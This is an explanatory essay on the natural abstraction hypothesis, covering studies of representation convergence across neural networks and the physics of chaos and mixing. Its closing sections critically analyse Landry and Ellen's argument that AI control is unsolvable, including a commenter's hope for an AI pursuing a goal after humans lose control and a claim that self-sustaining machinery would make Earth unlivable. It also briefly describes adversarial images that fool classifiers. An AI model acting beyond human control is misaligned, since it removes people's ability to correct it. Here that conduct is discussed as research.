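Two networks can contain the same information and still get a low score. Suppose each network records the size of a car and the angle of the photograph, but one stretches the size scale by a factor of ten and the other stretches the angle scale by the same factor. If the cars are spread evenly over both scales, the networks will share only about one neighbour in eight, for a score of about 0.13. Yet multiplying one scale and dividing the other would turn either network's embeddings into the other's. The score of 0.16 is therefore compatible with a good deal of shared information.

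A score can also be too high. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that unrelated embeddings get a positive score on such measures, and that the score grows with the number of values in each embedding. If two networks gave each of 1,024 items 100 random numbers, the usual form of CKA would be about 0.09. With 1,024 random numbers per item, it would be about 0.5. Larger networks usually have longer embeddings, so they can appear to converge even when they have nothing in common.

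Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers often report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, whereas two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks get more chances at a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the pairs, so that each image was matched with the wrong caption, and recalculating the best score each time. They then counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling typically produced. After this correction, the convergence in the global measures largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. This is a problem for the original theory because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, the idealised proof implies that the distances should agree too.

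*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixed up two differences, because the local measure ignored distances while the global ones depended on them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap also survived the correction, and it generally rose with model capability. The rise flattened out when the lengths of the shared links also had to match closely.

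The result suggests that networks converge on which items are related rather than on how far apart they are. But the tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the agreement may reflect local rather than global structure.

### Coarse agreement between images and text

With only 1,024 items, two networks may have the same nearest neighbour for an item because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding candidates. For one image model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million candidates, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve items. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger sets, so having more candidates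 does not by itself explain the fall.

When Koepke and colleagues instead let the number of neighbours grow in proportion to the number of candidates, the score between images and text stayed stable. The two kinds of model group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

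Missing information explains part of the difference. Longer captions brought the models closer, but the improvement stopped at about 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. Another part comes from how agreement is measured. When Koepke and colleagues gave each image several captions, or each caption several images, the score fell even though the models hadn't changed.

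They also checked whether stronger language models still align better with vision models. They tested 55 language models, including many released after the original study. When they measured strength with tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models did not follow the old trend, and their alignment with a vision model levelled off. When they used two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued, but only if alignment was measured by neighbour overlap. Each comparison used a fixed vision model, whose limits might have caused the levelling off, although the result was the same with four sizes of that model.

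These findings count more against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis than against Wentworth's hypothesis. A natural latent contains only what each part determines by itself, so his hypothesis gives no reason to expect agreement about a car's pose when the caption doesn't mention it. It does predict agreement about the categories that both the picture and the caption reveal, and the models' representations do agree there. But a theory based on human labelling habits would predict the same agreement, so this result doesn't favour Wentworth's explanation.

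### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem describes something closer to a successful translation between two networks than to a neighbour score. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that learns to translate between two text models' embeddings without seeing any text embedded by both. It trains on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other.

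A second network is trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec is trained to make them indistinguishable. A translated embedding could still look real but represent the wrong text, so training also requires that translating an embedding there and back recover the original, and that similarities between passages stay the same. When Jha and colleagues removed either requirement for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

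A translation counted as correct if the closest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target model came from the same text. Between models built on different base networks, 82% to 100% of translations were correct, compared with one in 8,192 for random guessing. On medical records, which were unlike the training data, the range for these pairs was 1% to 60%. The method also worked poorly with CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text. At most 35% of translations into CLIP were correct, and translations from two of the five text models almost never were.

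The successes show that a translation can exist that a computer can evaluate. But both sets of passages came from the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, so the system could rely on the two sets of embeddings having nearly the same overall shape. That might not be true of two minds with different experiences. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

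### Whether convergence depends on shared circumstances

All these networks learn from human data, and people with similar aims designed them. Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when minds converge, they do so almost entirely because of such similarities rather than because of the structure of the world.

Harwood imagines a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player gets points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another gets points for making the central square black and the rim white. If both have limited memory, the first will probably form the concept "top half" and the second "central square". A player with plenty of memory could learn a separate rule for each pixel and form neither concept. Harwood concludes that we should expect two minds to converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, and that a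 hypothesis with all these conditions is close to trivial.

The pixel game is a weak counterexample to Wentworth's version, though. The pixels start in a random arrangement, so if each is set independently, none provides information about the others. "Top half" is useful for scoring points but doesn't summarise anything relevant at a distance. One reader suggested putting both players on the same board, where each would need the other's concept to predict what happens to the pixels.

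Wentworth accepts that minds need to share most of their environment to converge on the same summaries. He thinks different senses only raise the level of ability needed for convergence, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but eventually found both concepts useful. He says one of the clearest ways to falsify his hypothesis would be to find that minds with different goals and constraints don't converge, provided that those goals and constraints reward general ability and the minds achieve it.

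Researchers could test this by training agents with different goals in one rich environment and comparing their concepts as they become more capable. If Wentworth is right, the differences should shrink, and less capable agents should draw different concepts from one discrete set rather than from a continuous range. If Harwood is right, the differences should persist and depend on the agents' goals. The comparisons between image and text models address only a small part of this question, because the models differ in their type of input but not in their goals. The levelling off that Koepke and colleagues found is mild evidence for Harwood's view.

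*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that convergence is common but compares it to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but that shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look quite different. Similarly, minds might converge only while they share certain features of design, data and scale.

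The post's main example is image classifiers. A classifier and a person agree about ordinary photographs of apples, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster. One research group trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required a consistent answer. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could recognise, such as giving an elephant green skin and spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. This suggests that the human-like concept depended on a constraint that ordinary classifiers lack.

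A defender of natural abstractions could reply that real objects remain the same objects when seen from farther away, so a sufficiently capable learner would discover the constraint for itself. Researchers could test this by searching for images that independently designed systems classify differently. The results would favour Wentworth if such images became rare as ordinary classifiers improved, even without the added constraint, and the contingent view if they became rare only when the systems shared a particular design. The answer matters in practice because an AI system whose concept of goodness matched ours in familiar cases might still diverge from it under strong optimisation.

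A related explanation is that current models converge on the human view of the world. People decide what to photograph and write about, and cameras record roughly the wavelengths that people can see. Most objects in the data are also of a size that people can handle. An image model and a language model might therefore represent chairs similarly because both have learned what interests people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that researchers often try to build systems that reason as humans do. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that aliens would share our arithmetic and geometry, but would share concepts such as money and promises mainly if they studied human data.

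To distinguish this explanation from Wentworth's, researchers would need to record a familiar environment without anyone selecting the data. They could, for example, leave sonar and chemical sensors running in a forest and train a model on the results. If Wentworth is right, a capable model would develop something equivalent to the concept of a tree. If that concept appeared only in models trained on human photographs or text, the human-data explanation would look much stronger. A model that had never received data from a forest would not count against either view.

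### Shared summaries and shared omissions

Even perfect convergence would not show that the shared summaries can predict the future. The similarity scores compare how two networks arrange the same set of items, and a translation between embeddings shows that one can be recovered from the other. Neither tests whether the information in the networks' representations determines what happens next.

Suppose a hundred observers all summarise the ten coins by the number of heads. They all make the same forecast, so asking a second observer adds nothing. When the count is five, for example, they all give an even chance of ending with ten heads. Someone who looked only at the leftmost coin would forecast every table correctly, even though nobody else uses that summary. For the same reason, if two weather forecasters rely on the same averages and both leave out the same small eddies, their agreement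 is weak evidence that either forecast is right.

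## What chaos makes unpredictable and what it leaves predictable

Whether a forecaster can safely ignore a small eddy depends on how fast its effects grow. Tiny differences grow in a chaotic system, which mathematicians call sensitive dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, every starting state has neighbours, however close, that eventually move far away from it, whether quickly or slowly. In the strong form, almost all of a state's neighbours move away from it exponentially fast. People who talk about chaos usually mean the strong form.

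Let $\delta(0)$ be the small distance between two starting states and $\delta(t)$ the distance between them after time $t$. In the strong form, while the distance is still small,

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta(0)\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. Falasco, Saggiorato and Vulpiani (2014), in *About the role of chaos and coarse graining in Statistical Mechanics*, define it as

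$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\delta(0)\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta(0)}$$

The starting distance must shrink to zero before $t$ goes to infinity. Two states of the same sealed box can only differ by so much, so if we fixed the starting distance, the logarithm would stop growing while $t$ kept increasing, and the formula would give zero for every bounded system.

### Why precision buys little time

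A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. If the initial error is $\delta$ and the tolerated error is $\Delta$, setting $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ gives the predictability horizon:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Suppose errors double every two days. An error that starts at a thousandth of the tolerated size will reach that size in about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only another 20 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error about $10^{55}$ times smaller than the tolerated one. If errors grew in proportion to time instead, a thousandfold better measurement would make the forecast horizon about a thousand times longer.

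The formula treats the growth rate as constant, but $\lambda$ is only an average. The encyclopedia gives the example of an error that is multiplied by 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. It ends up 32 times larger, an average factor of 2 per step. But it shrank on the third step, so a forecaster who knew the details could be more confident at that point. The exponent also describes infinitely small errors, whereas real errors are finite. In some systems, the smallest errors grow so much faster than large ones that there may be a limit to how far ahead we can predict, however precise the initial measurements are.

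Forecasts can be very good within the horizon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable, noting that the evening weather forecast is useful even though the weather is chaotic. Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can still give long-run frequencies.

### Chaos, randomness and exponential growth

A chaotic system is deterministic, so the same exact state always leads to the same future, but it can look random to someone who sees only part of the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) uses the baker's transformation as an example. Each step starts with a square of dough one unit wide, stretches it to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. The same step is then repeated.

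To follow one point in the dough, write its horizontal and vertical positions in binary, as $x = 0.a_1a_2a_3\ldots$ and $y = 0.b_1b_2b_3\ldots$ One step of kneading turns them into

$$x = 0.a_2a_3a_4\ldots \qquad\qquad y = 0.a_1b_1b_2\ldots$$

The first binary digit of $x$ shows whether the point is in the left half (0) or the right half (1). After $n$ steps, the first digit is $a_{n+1}$. If we measure the starting $x$ to ten binary digits, which is about one part in a thousand, we can tell which half the point is in now and for the next nine steps. After that we can only guess. Forecasting each extra step requires one more digit. For a starting point chosen at random, the sequence of lefts and rights has the same statistics as a series of fair coin flips, even though a fixed rule produced it.

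Exponential growth of errors isn't enough for chaos. One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of a colony of about 1,000 cells that doubles every hour. If the initial count is off by 1%, or 10 cells, the error after ten hours is 10,240 cells. But the colony has grown to about a million cells, so the error is still 1%. The distance between two such colonies grows exponentially, so the Lyapunov exponent is positive, but the system isn't chaotic because the growth is unbounded. In a chaotic system the motion stays within bounds, so an error that keeps growing eventually covers the whole range of possibilities. Chaotic systems stretch small differences and then fold the result back into the same space, as a baker does with dough.

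A rolling wheel shows what folding does. Suppose we know that a wheel has turned through 31.4 radians, give or take 10%. That is five full turns, give or take half a turn. We have a decent estimate of how far the wheel has rolled, but we don't know where a mark on its rim is now.

### Mixing

The physicist J. Willard Gibbs explained mixing with a drink. If we pour scotch into a glass of water so that it makes up a tenth of the drink, then after enough stirring it will make up about a tenth of every sip, wherever in the glass we poured it.

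For a dynamical system, the glass is the set of possible states, and $\mu(A)$ is the share of that set inside a region $A$. Let $T_nB$ be the region that the states in $B$ occupy after $n$ steps. The system is mixing if, for all regions $A$ and $B$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mu(T_nB \cap A) = \mu(B)\,\mu(A)$$

Dividing both sides by $\mu(B)$ shows that, among the states that started in $B$, the fraction now in $A$ approaches $\mu(A)$, the probability a forecaster would give without knowing where the system started. For any summary $M$ with a finite number of values, the mutual information between $M(x_0)$ and $M(x_t)$ falls to zero. Physicists normally apply the definition to states with the same energy, because an isolated system's energy doesn't change.

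A weaker property is ergodicity, which means that over a long enough time the system spends time in each region in proportion to the region's size. The past of an ergodic system can still help predict its future. For example, suppose a pointer on a dial moves by the same angle every second, and the angle is chosen so that the pointer never returns exactly to an earlier position. Over time, the pointer visits equal-sized parts of the dial equally often. But if we know its starting position to within one degree, we know its position to within one degree forever.

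### Billiard balls and gas molecules

Wentworth's example of chaos is a frictionless billiard table on which perfectly round balls bounce without losing energy. Balls of radius $R$ stand in a line, with their centres a distance $L$ apart. A player shoots along the line but is off by a tiny angle $\Delta\theta$.

After travelling a distance $L$, the ball is off to one side by about $L\Delta\theta$. When it touches the next ball, their centres are $2R$ apart, and the struck ball moves off along the line joining them. The offset tilts that line by about $L\Delta\theta/2R$. Each collision therefore multiplies the angular error by about $L/2R$.

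The exact factor for small errors is $L/2R - 1$, because the ball travels only $L - 2R$ before it makes contact. The correction matters when the balls are close together. If their centres are less than two diameters apart, the factor is below 1 and the error shrinks at each collision. With wider gaps, the error after $n$ collisions is

$$\Delta\theta_n \approx \left(\frac{L}{2R} - 1\right)^{n} \Delta\theta$$

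If the balls' centres are five diameters apart, the error grows by a factor of 4 at each collision. An initial error of one microradian puts the first ball less than a micrometre off line on an ordinary pool table, but it grows to about one radian (roughly 60°) after ten collisions. In practice, the moving ball would miss the next one after nine collisions, when the error is about 15°. A player whose aim was a thousand times better would get about five more collisions.

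Gas molecules are much farther apart relative to their size, so their errors grow faster. *Deterministic Chaos and the Foundations of the Kinetic Theory of Gases* analyses a model in which a particle moves among fixed, widely spaced disks. It measures how sharply two neighbouring paths diverge using the distance back to the point where they would cross if traced backwards. A collision typically shortens this distance from about the average flight length between collisions to at most half a disk's radius. If the particle then flies 100 radii to its next collision, the gap between the paths grows at least 200-fold. *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities* calculates the exponent for a dilute gas in which all the particles move, and simulations of hard spheres and disks agree with the result.

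A molecule in ordinary air travels about 200 times its own diameter between collisions, which happen about every 0.15 nanoseconds. If each collision multiplies an error by 100, fifteen collisions will use up thirty decimal places of precision in about two nanoseconds.

### Why conserved quantities survive

The laws governing the balls are reversible as well as deterministic, so the exact later state contains all the information in the earlier one. In Wentworth's explanation, we lose predictability because we can measure only the leading digits of each position and velocity. As the system evolves, its large-scale state comes to depend on digits further and further along, which we don't know.

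In the baker's square, for example, the digit $a_1$ tells us which half the point started in. After $n$ steps, $a_1$ has become the $n$th digit of $y$, a detail too fine to notice, and which half the point is in now depends on a digit we never measured. Our original measurement is still true of the later state, but it no longer helps us predict anything we can see. On a billiard table the digits combine in a more complicated way, so we know a lot about how they are related but little about any one of them, as with the two hidden coins that match.

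Energy behaves differently. The total energy of the balls is the same after each collision as before it, so if we know it to within 1% at the start, we know it to within 1% a million collisions later. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. Wentworth concludes that these quantities summarise everything we know that is relevant to the system's distant future. If $O_0$ is everything an observer has measured at the start, then for large $t$ and at any resolution the observer can measure,

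$$P(x_t \mid O_0) \approx P(x_t \mid E, N, V)$$

where $E$ is the energy, $N$ the number of balls and $V$ the size of the container. These contain the same information as the pressure, temperature and volume of an ideal gas.

The argument requires some uncertainty about the starting state or some noise from outside, but a tiny amount is enough. Someone who knew the exact starting state of an isolated system, and could calculate with unlimited precision, would lose no information about its later states.

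Gas pressure is so steady because it averages over a huge number of molecules, not because their motion is chaotic. Suppose ten small balls have been bouncing around a table for a long time. We might have no usable information about them except $E$, $N$ and $V$, from which we can only infer that the left half of the table probably contains between three and seven balls. But in a litre of air, the left half of the container has half the molecules to within about six parts in a trillion.

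Falasco and colleagues discuss a theorem by the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin that makes this precise for quantities, such as kinetic energy, that are sums of one contribution from each particle. For a gas of $N$ particles that don't interact, the long-run average of such a quantity differs from its average over all states of the same energy by a relative amount larger than $C_1N^{-1/4}$ only in a small fraction of cases, at most $C_2N^{-1/4}$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Under the same assumptions, the quantity is nearly constant across those states. Mazur and van der Linden later extended the result to particles with short-range forces. None of these results requires chaos. Chaos explains why extra measurements of a gas soon stop helping, but a few conserved quantities are enough to predict the pressure so accurately because the gas has so many particles.

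### Systems that do not mix

Mathematicians have proved that systems of hard balls have the mixing property that Wentworth's argument needs. Bálint, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *What mathematical billiards teach us about statistical physics?*, recount how Yakov Sinai proved in 1970 that a system of two colliding disks is ergodic. Nándor Simányi eventually completed the proof for any number of balls in any number of dimensions. The balls move in a box where a ball that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side, and their energy and total momentum are fixed. *Unconditional Proof of the Boltzmann-Sinai Ergodic Hypothesis* (2008) also derives the Bernoulli property, which is stronger than mixing.

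Wentworth goes further and says that most dynamical systems behave like this by default, but the evidence for that is much weaker. According to Bálint and colleagues, mathematicians and physicists agree that ergodic systems are the exception among energy-conserving systems with a fixed number of particles. It is still unclear what happens as the number of particles grows without limit, which is the case closest to a real gas.

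Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam found a well-known exception in the 1950s, when they simulated a chain of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. Such a chain has natural patterns of vibration, called modes. With perfectly linear springs, the modes would never exchange energy. Fermi and his colleagues put all the energy into one mode and expected the nonlinearity to spread it evenly among the others, but at low energies this didn't happen.

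Falasco and colleagues show the same effect in a chain with 32 modes. When the energy per mass was 1.2 in their units, the modes came to share the energy equally, but when it was 0.07 they did not. Below the threshold, a longer simulation makes no difference, so knowing which mode received the energy could allow better long-range predictions than knowing only the total. The chain has a positive Lyapunov exponent at every energy, so chaos by itself doesn't guarantee that only the total energy matters. The KAM theorem helps to explain this. It shows that a small enough disturbance to a perfectly regular system usually leaves most of its regular motion intact.

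A perfectly regular system is even harder to summarise. If it has $N$ positions and $N$ momenta, physicists can describe it by $N$ quantities that never change and $N$ angles that advance at constant rates. Errors in the angles grow only in proportion to time. Almost everything we measure about such a system therefore stays useful for a long time, which makes the system easy to forecast but means a summary can leave out very little. A small summary of the kind Wentworth wants is possible only if the system is chaotic enough to make most of its details useless.

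### How long is long enough

Mixing is defined by what happens as time goes to infinity, and the definition doesn't specify how fast it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mathematicians can construct systems that have an even stronger property than mixing, but in which the influence of the past fades as slowly as they like.

For some microscopic details, the wait is absurd. Falasco and colleagues estimate how long we would have to watch $N$ particles for the time they spend in one small region of states to match that region's share of the whole. If each position and momentum has a range of size $L$ and the region covers a part of it of size $l$, the time is roughly

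$$\tau \sim \tau_0 \left(\frac{L}{l}\right)^{6N}$$

where $\tau_0$ is a characteristic time of the system. Suppose that $\tau_0$ is a picosecond and the region covers half of each range. For ten particles the time is about thirteen days. For twenty, it is about three million times the age of the universe.

Gas pressure settles quickly because the gas doesn't have to visit all its possible states first. Other large-scale quantities take longer. If one end of a metre-long tube of still air is warmer than the other, conduction takes hours to even out the temperature. Until then, a forecaster would do better with a list of temperatures along the tube than with the air's total energy. So the number of quantities worth knowing depends on how far ahead we want to predict.

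The time also has an upper limit, because no real system is perfectly isolated. Friction stops the balls on a real table within seconds, and even a good vacuum flask slowly leaks heat. A summary made of conserved quantities works well only after most other information has become useless and before the conserved quantities have leaked away. That period is long for gas in a good container, but it may not exist for other systems.

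### How large the summary is

Chaos doesn't guarantee a small summary. Wentworth imagines a system with a mole of variables (about $6 \times 10^{23}$) whose summary needs a mole minus ten million variables. That summary would be smaller than the system but useless. He says that summaries are much smaller in practice, and that their size is ultimately an empirical question.

The Lyapunov exponent of the molecules doesn't determine how predictable a summary is either. Falasco and colleagues describe simulations of $N = 10^4$ to $10^7$ chaotic units, each influenced by the average of the others. Very small errors in the average grew at the fast rate of the individual units until they reached about $1/\sqrt{N}$, then grew at a slower rate characteristic of the average. A forecaster who only cares about errors larger than that would therefore have a longer horizon than the microscopic exponent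 suggests.

Information can also last a long time without a conservation law. One reader pointed out to Wentworth that genes have lasting effects because bodies keep copying them, and that people protect their belongings from chance events by locking their doors. Wentworth replied that genes are a good abstraction, since a summary can describe a small part of a system rather than the whole. This seems right, but it means that we can't use the billiard argument to work out which facts about living things will last. For that, we would have to know what copies or protects them.

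The same gap affects most everyday concepts. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares Wentworth's hope that concepts like "tree" and "window" resemble energy in a gas, but he points out that windows, unlike energy, are not conserved, so the idea needs a looser condition. One possibility is to look for properties of an object that we could infer from its surroundings, which is close to the redundancy condition for natural latents. Wentworth says that physical chaos does not account for all human abstractions. He bases the general claim on information that is relevant far away, and treats chaos as one reason so little information is.

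### Hiding information without chaos

Wentworth gives a second argument that doesn't need real numbers with infinitely many digits. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short string of random bits into a much longer string. If the generator is secure, no efficient program can distinguish the longer string from a truly random one, so a few unknown bits can hide many known ones.

Suppose someone encrypts a terabyte of text with a secret 256-bit key. In principle, the encrypted file leaves at most 256 bits of uncertainty about the text, because anyone with the file and the key could recover all of it. Without the key, though, no computer we could build could distinguish the file from noise. Wentworth suggests that many discrete systems work like this, and that an observer with limited computing power can track only a few quantities that don't get scrambled.

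This version applies to digital systems as well as physical ones, but it is more speculative. Wentworth says it assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Cryptographers need the stronger assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Even if that is true, it shows only that some systems scramble information this well. Ciphers are designed to do so, but we would need further evidence that an ecosystem or an economy does the same.

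### Predicting a single molecule

Even someone interested in an unusual detail of a chaotic system may have to predict it from an ordinary summary, such as temperature. Soares considers a person who wants to predict the velocity of one particular molecule in a box of gas a long time from now. With perfect knowledge and enough computing power, this person could calculate it. Otherwise, the best forecast is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each velocity from the temperature alone. For a nitrogen molecule at room temperature, the forecast for velocity in any given direction is zero, give or take about 300 metres per second.

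Soares argues that there is almost nothing between these two forecasts. Once a mind understands the temperature, more intelligence doesn't improve its forecast, even for a superintelligence, unless it can run a perfect simulation. The growth of errors in air supports his argument. If each collision multiplies errors by 100, an instrument a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only one or two collisions, or about 0.2 nanoseconds.

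Martín Soto, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with Wentworth, arguing that natural abstractions still depend on what the observer wants. Pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns. But someone who cares only about the position of one molecule has no reason to keep track of pressure, since the molecule could be anywhere in the box at any pressure.

Wentworth replied that the observer can't choose which facts are predictable. The molecule's later position is part of the gas's later state, and nothing the observer can measure now predicts it better than pressure, volume and temperature do. He allowed an exception for someone who wanted only the tenth digit of the position, who would need no summary because no feasible measurement would improve on a guess.

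The two claims are compatible. Wentworth claims that the summary is sufficient, meaning that it leaves out nothing that would help. Soto claims that most of the summary doesn't help with this question. We know from the volume that the molecule is somewhere in the box, and knowing the temperature doesn't narrow down where. A mind that cared only about the molecule's position could ignore the temperature without losing accuracy, but it would have nothing better to use instead.

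Soto also argued that what counts as a summary depends on the observer's senses, because a summary condenses what an observer can detect. Wentworth agreed, though he still expects capable minds to overcome such differences. He gave the example of a game whose players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, they all have reason to gather resources and information useful under many different rules.

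The horizon formula also implies that more precise instruments would help little with long-range forecasts, because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision. An observer with instruments a million times more precise than ours would see the gas very differently over the next nanosecond and might use quite different concepts to describe it. But for the gas a week from now, both observers could predict only the same few quantities. This doesn't apply to systems that fail to mix, where better instruments could stay useful for much longer.

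If Wentworth is right, a mind that uses natural abstractions should be unable to predict where a particular molecule will be tomorrow, so its failure to do so is not evidence against the hypothesis. The argument also applies to many things we can easily see. After enough collisions, for example, nobody can predict which side of the table a particular ball will be on. Chaos should leave a few quantities predictable, but they may not include the ones people care about.

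## The objection that abstractions describe chaotic outcomes only afterwards

Landry and Ellen's objection starts from the possibility that chaos might scramble the quantities people care about. It appears most fully in the comments under Ellen's June 2023 post on the control problem. One commenter had given up on keeping humans in charge of a powerful AI and hoped instead to give it a goal that would still lead to good results after humans lost control.

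The commenter assumed that the AI actually pursues the goal its developers give it, and that some natural abstractions are stable enough for a goal stated in them to keep its meaning as the AI revises its model of the world. They favoured goals written entirely in mathematics. The developers would give the AI such a goal and let it do whatever it thought necessary.

Ellen answered that even if someone could write such a goal, it would not make the AI safe in the long term. He argued that an AI that maintains itself has to keep learning and replacing worn-out parts, and that the replacements are never perfect copies. Its effects on its surroundings influence what it learns next and which of its parts survive. He called natural abstractions "leaky" and quoted a passage from a linked text to explain why.

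Landry very probably wrote the passage. Ellen did not name its author in that comment, but he credits Landry with all the technical arguments in the post. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen also links to a page about error correction on Landry's website. He says Landry wrote the page after a physicist insisted that good enough error-correcting code would solve the whole problem.

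### The argument in steps

In plainer words, Landry's passage makes five claims:

1. Some aspects of the world are predictable, at some levels of abstraction, some of the time. It doesn't follow that all aspects are always predictable at every level.
2. Local details can drop out or become irreversibly distorted as information travels, and still have large effects over a much wider area.
3. A distant observer cannot use natural abstractions to simulate, accurately and comprehensively, the long-term consequences of chaotic interactions between changes too small to measure.
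4. Abstractions can capture phenomena that are highly sensitive to such changes only as "post-hoc categorizations" of how things turned out.
5. Complex systems, including human bodies, amplify microscopic differences, and atomic physics makes some of those differences truly random. Humans and AI systems are therefore unpredictable in at least some respect all of the time.

Ellen extends the argument to safety by claiming that an AI can model only a tiny portion of its own side effects. Parts whose side effects help them last or multiply become more common, whether or not anyone planned it. Machines also need different conditions from people. Making computer chips, for example, involves extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals. Ellen concludes that self-sustaining machinery would eventually make the Earth unlivable for humans, and that no control system could correct enough of its effects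 to prevent this.

He distinguishes two versions of the conclusion. The weaker version is that nobody could ever guarantee that the risk of human extinction stays below some acceptable level. The stronger version is that extinction becomes certain over a long enough time.

The stronger conclusion is a high-level, long-range forecast about a chaotic system. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. If abstractions could only classify outcomes afterwards, he could not know this. He could reply that his first claim allows for some predictable aspects, and that natural selection produces a trend even when nobody can predict the path. That seems fair, but it lets his opponents look for predictable trends too. Whether people survive would then depend on how strong the selection is compared with whatever opposes it, which we cannot infer from the fact that the system is chaotic.

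### What Wentworth's account already grants

Wentworth would accept most of these claims. His billiard table is an example of the third, since nobody can predict where the balls will be after enough collisions. AI Impacts says such prediction tasks have a low skill ceiling, meaning that extra intelligence soon stops helping, but adds that the statistics of the motion are often still predictable.

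The two hidden coins show how lost details can have large effects even if, as he says, most details are irrelevant far away. Someone who is told only that the coins match learns nothing about either coin alone, but turning one of them over would have changed the report.

A detail can determine what happens far away even if nobody could infer the detail from the outcome. Knowing the detail in advance would not help anyone predict the outcome either. For example, if a report records only whether two coins match, someone who sets one coin to heads still has no idea whether the report will be "match" unless they also know about the other coin. Wentworth calls a detail irrelevant if knowing it does not improve anyone's predictions, even if it has enormous effects.

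In summarizing the hypothesis, Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* describes abstractions as summaries that "capture information relevant for prediction". A summary can capture all the relevant information and still predict very little if there is little to capture, as with next month's rain. The description therefore doesn't imply that abstractions predict well.

The appeal to atomic randomness adds less than it seems to. If atomic events are truly random, even an imaginary observer who could measure everything exactly couldn't predict the outcome. But for any real observer, a difference that can't be measured has the same effect as a random one.

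The remaining claim, about after-the-fact categories, is true of exact outcomes. But as with the ten coins, a summary that can't determine the outcome may still give the odds, and Landry's word "capture" could mean either. A detailed model of the molecules would do no better if it started from the same measurements, so the limit isn't specific to abstractions.

Another of Landry's arguments for unpredictability would apply even to an AI that knew the complete state of a deterministic world. He cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work as showing that most algorithms cannot be simplified. If the world is like such an algorithm, he argues, the only way to find out what it will do is to run the whole computation, and an AI inside the world could not finish that before the world itself did.

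Chaitin's results, however, are about a program's length, not its running time. A program that contains a million random digits, counts to a trillion and then prints the digits can't be made much shorter, but anyone can skip the counting and read the digits from the code. Even if there were no shortcut for predicting the world's complete state, there might be one for predicting a particular summary of it. For example, the number of balls on a billiard table is easy to predict even when their positions are hard to compute.

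### From some aspects to the ones that matter

Landry's passage ends with the claim that humans and AI are always unpredictable in some respect. To reach a conclusion about safety, he needs the claim that they are unpredictable in the respects that matter for safety. Write $U(a,t)$ for "aspect $a$ is unpredictable at time $t$", and let $s$ be one particular aspect, such as whether people are still alive. Then

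$$\forall t\,\exists a\;\, U(a,t) \quad \text{does not imply} \quad \forall t\;\, U(s,t)$$

The left side is true of a sealed box of gas, where the velocity of each molecule is always unpredictable. But the right side is false if $s$ is the pressure.

A defender of Landry might object that a gas is too easy a case because it doesn't amplify small differences into large-scale ones, as a roulette wheel does. Tiny differences in the throw decide where the ball lands, no practical summary of the throw is enough to predict the number, and the croupier can call red only after the ball stops. All five of Landry's claims hold for the wheel. Yet if gamblers at a European wheel with 37 pockets place a million one-euro bets on red, the casino will make about €27,000, give or take €1,000.

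The casino can also limit its losses without predicting anything. A winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, so if the casino caps such bets at €100, it can lose at most €3,500 on each. Bounding the outcomes and estimating their probabilities are both much easier than simulating the ball's path. Landry's third and fourth claims are about simulation, so he would need a separate argument to show that bounding outcomes and estimating probabilities are also infeasible.

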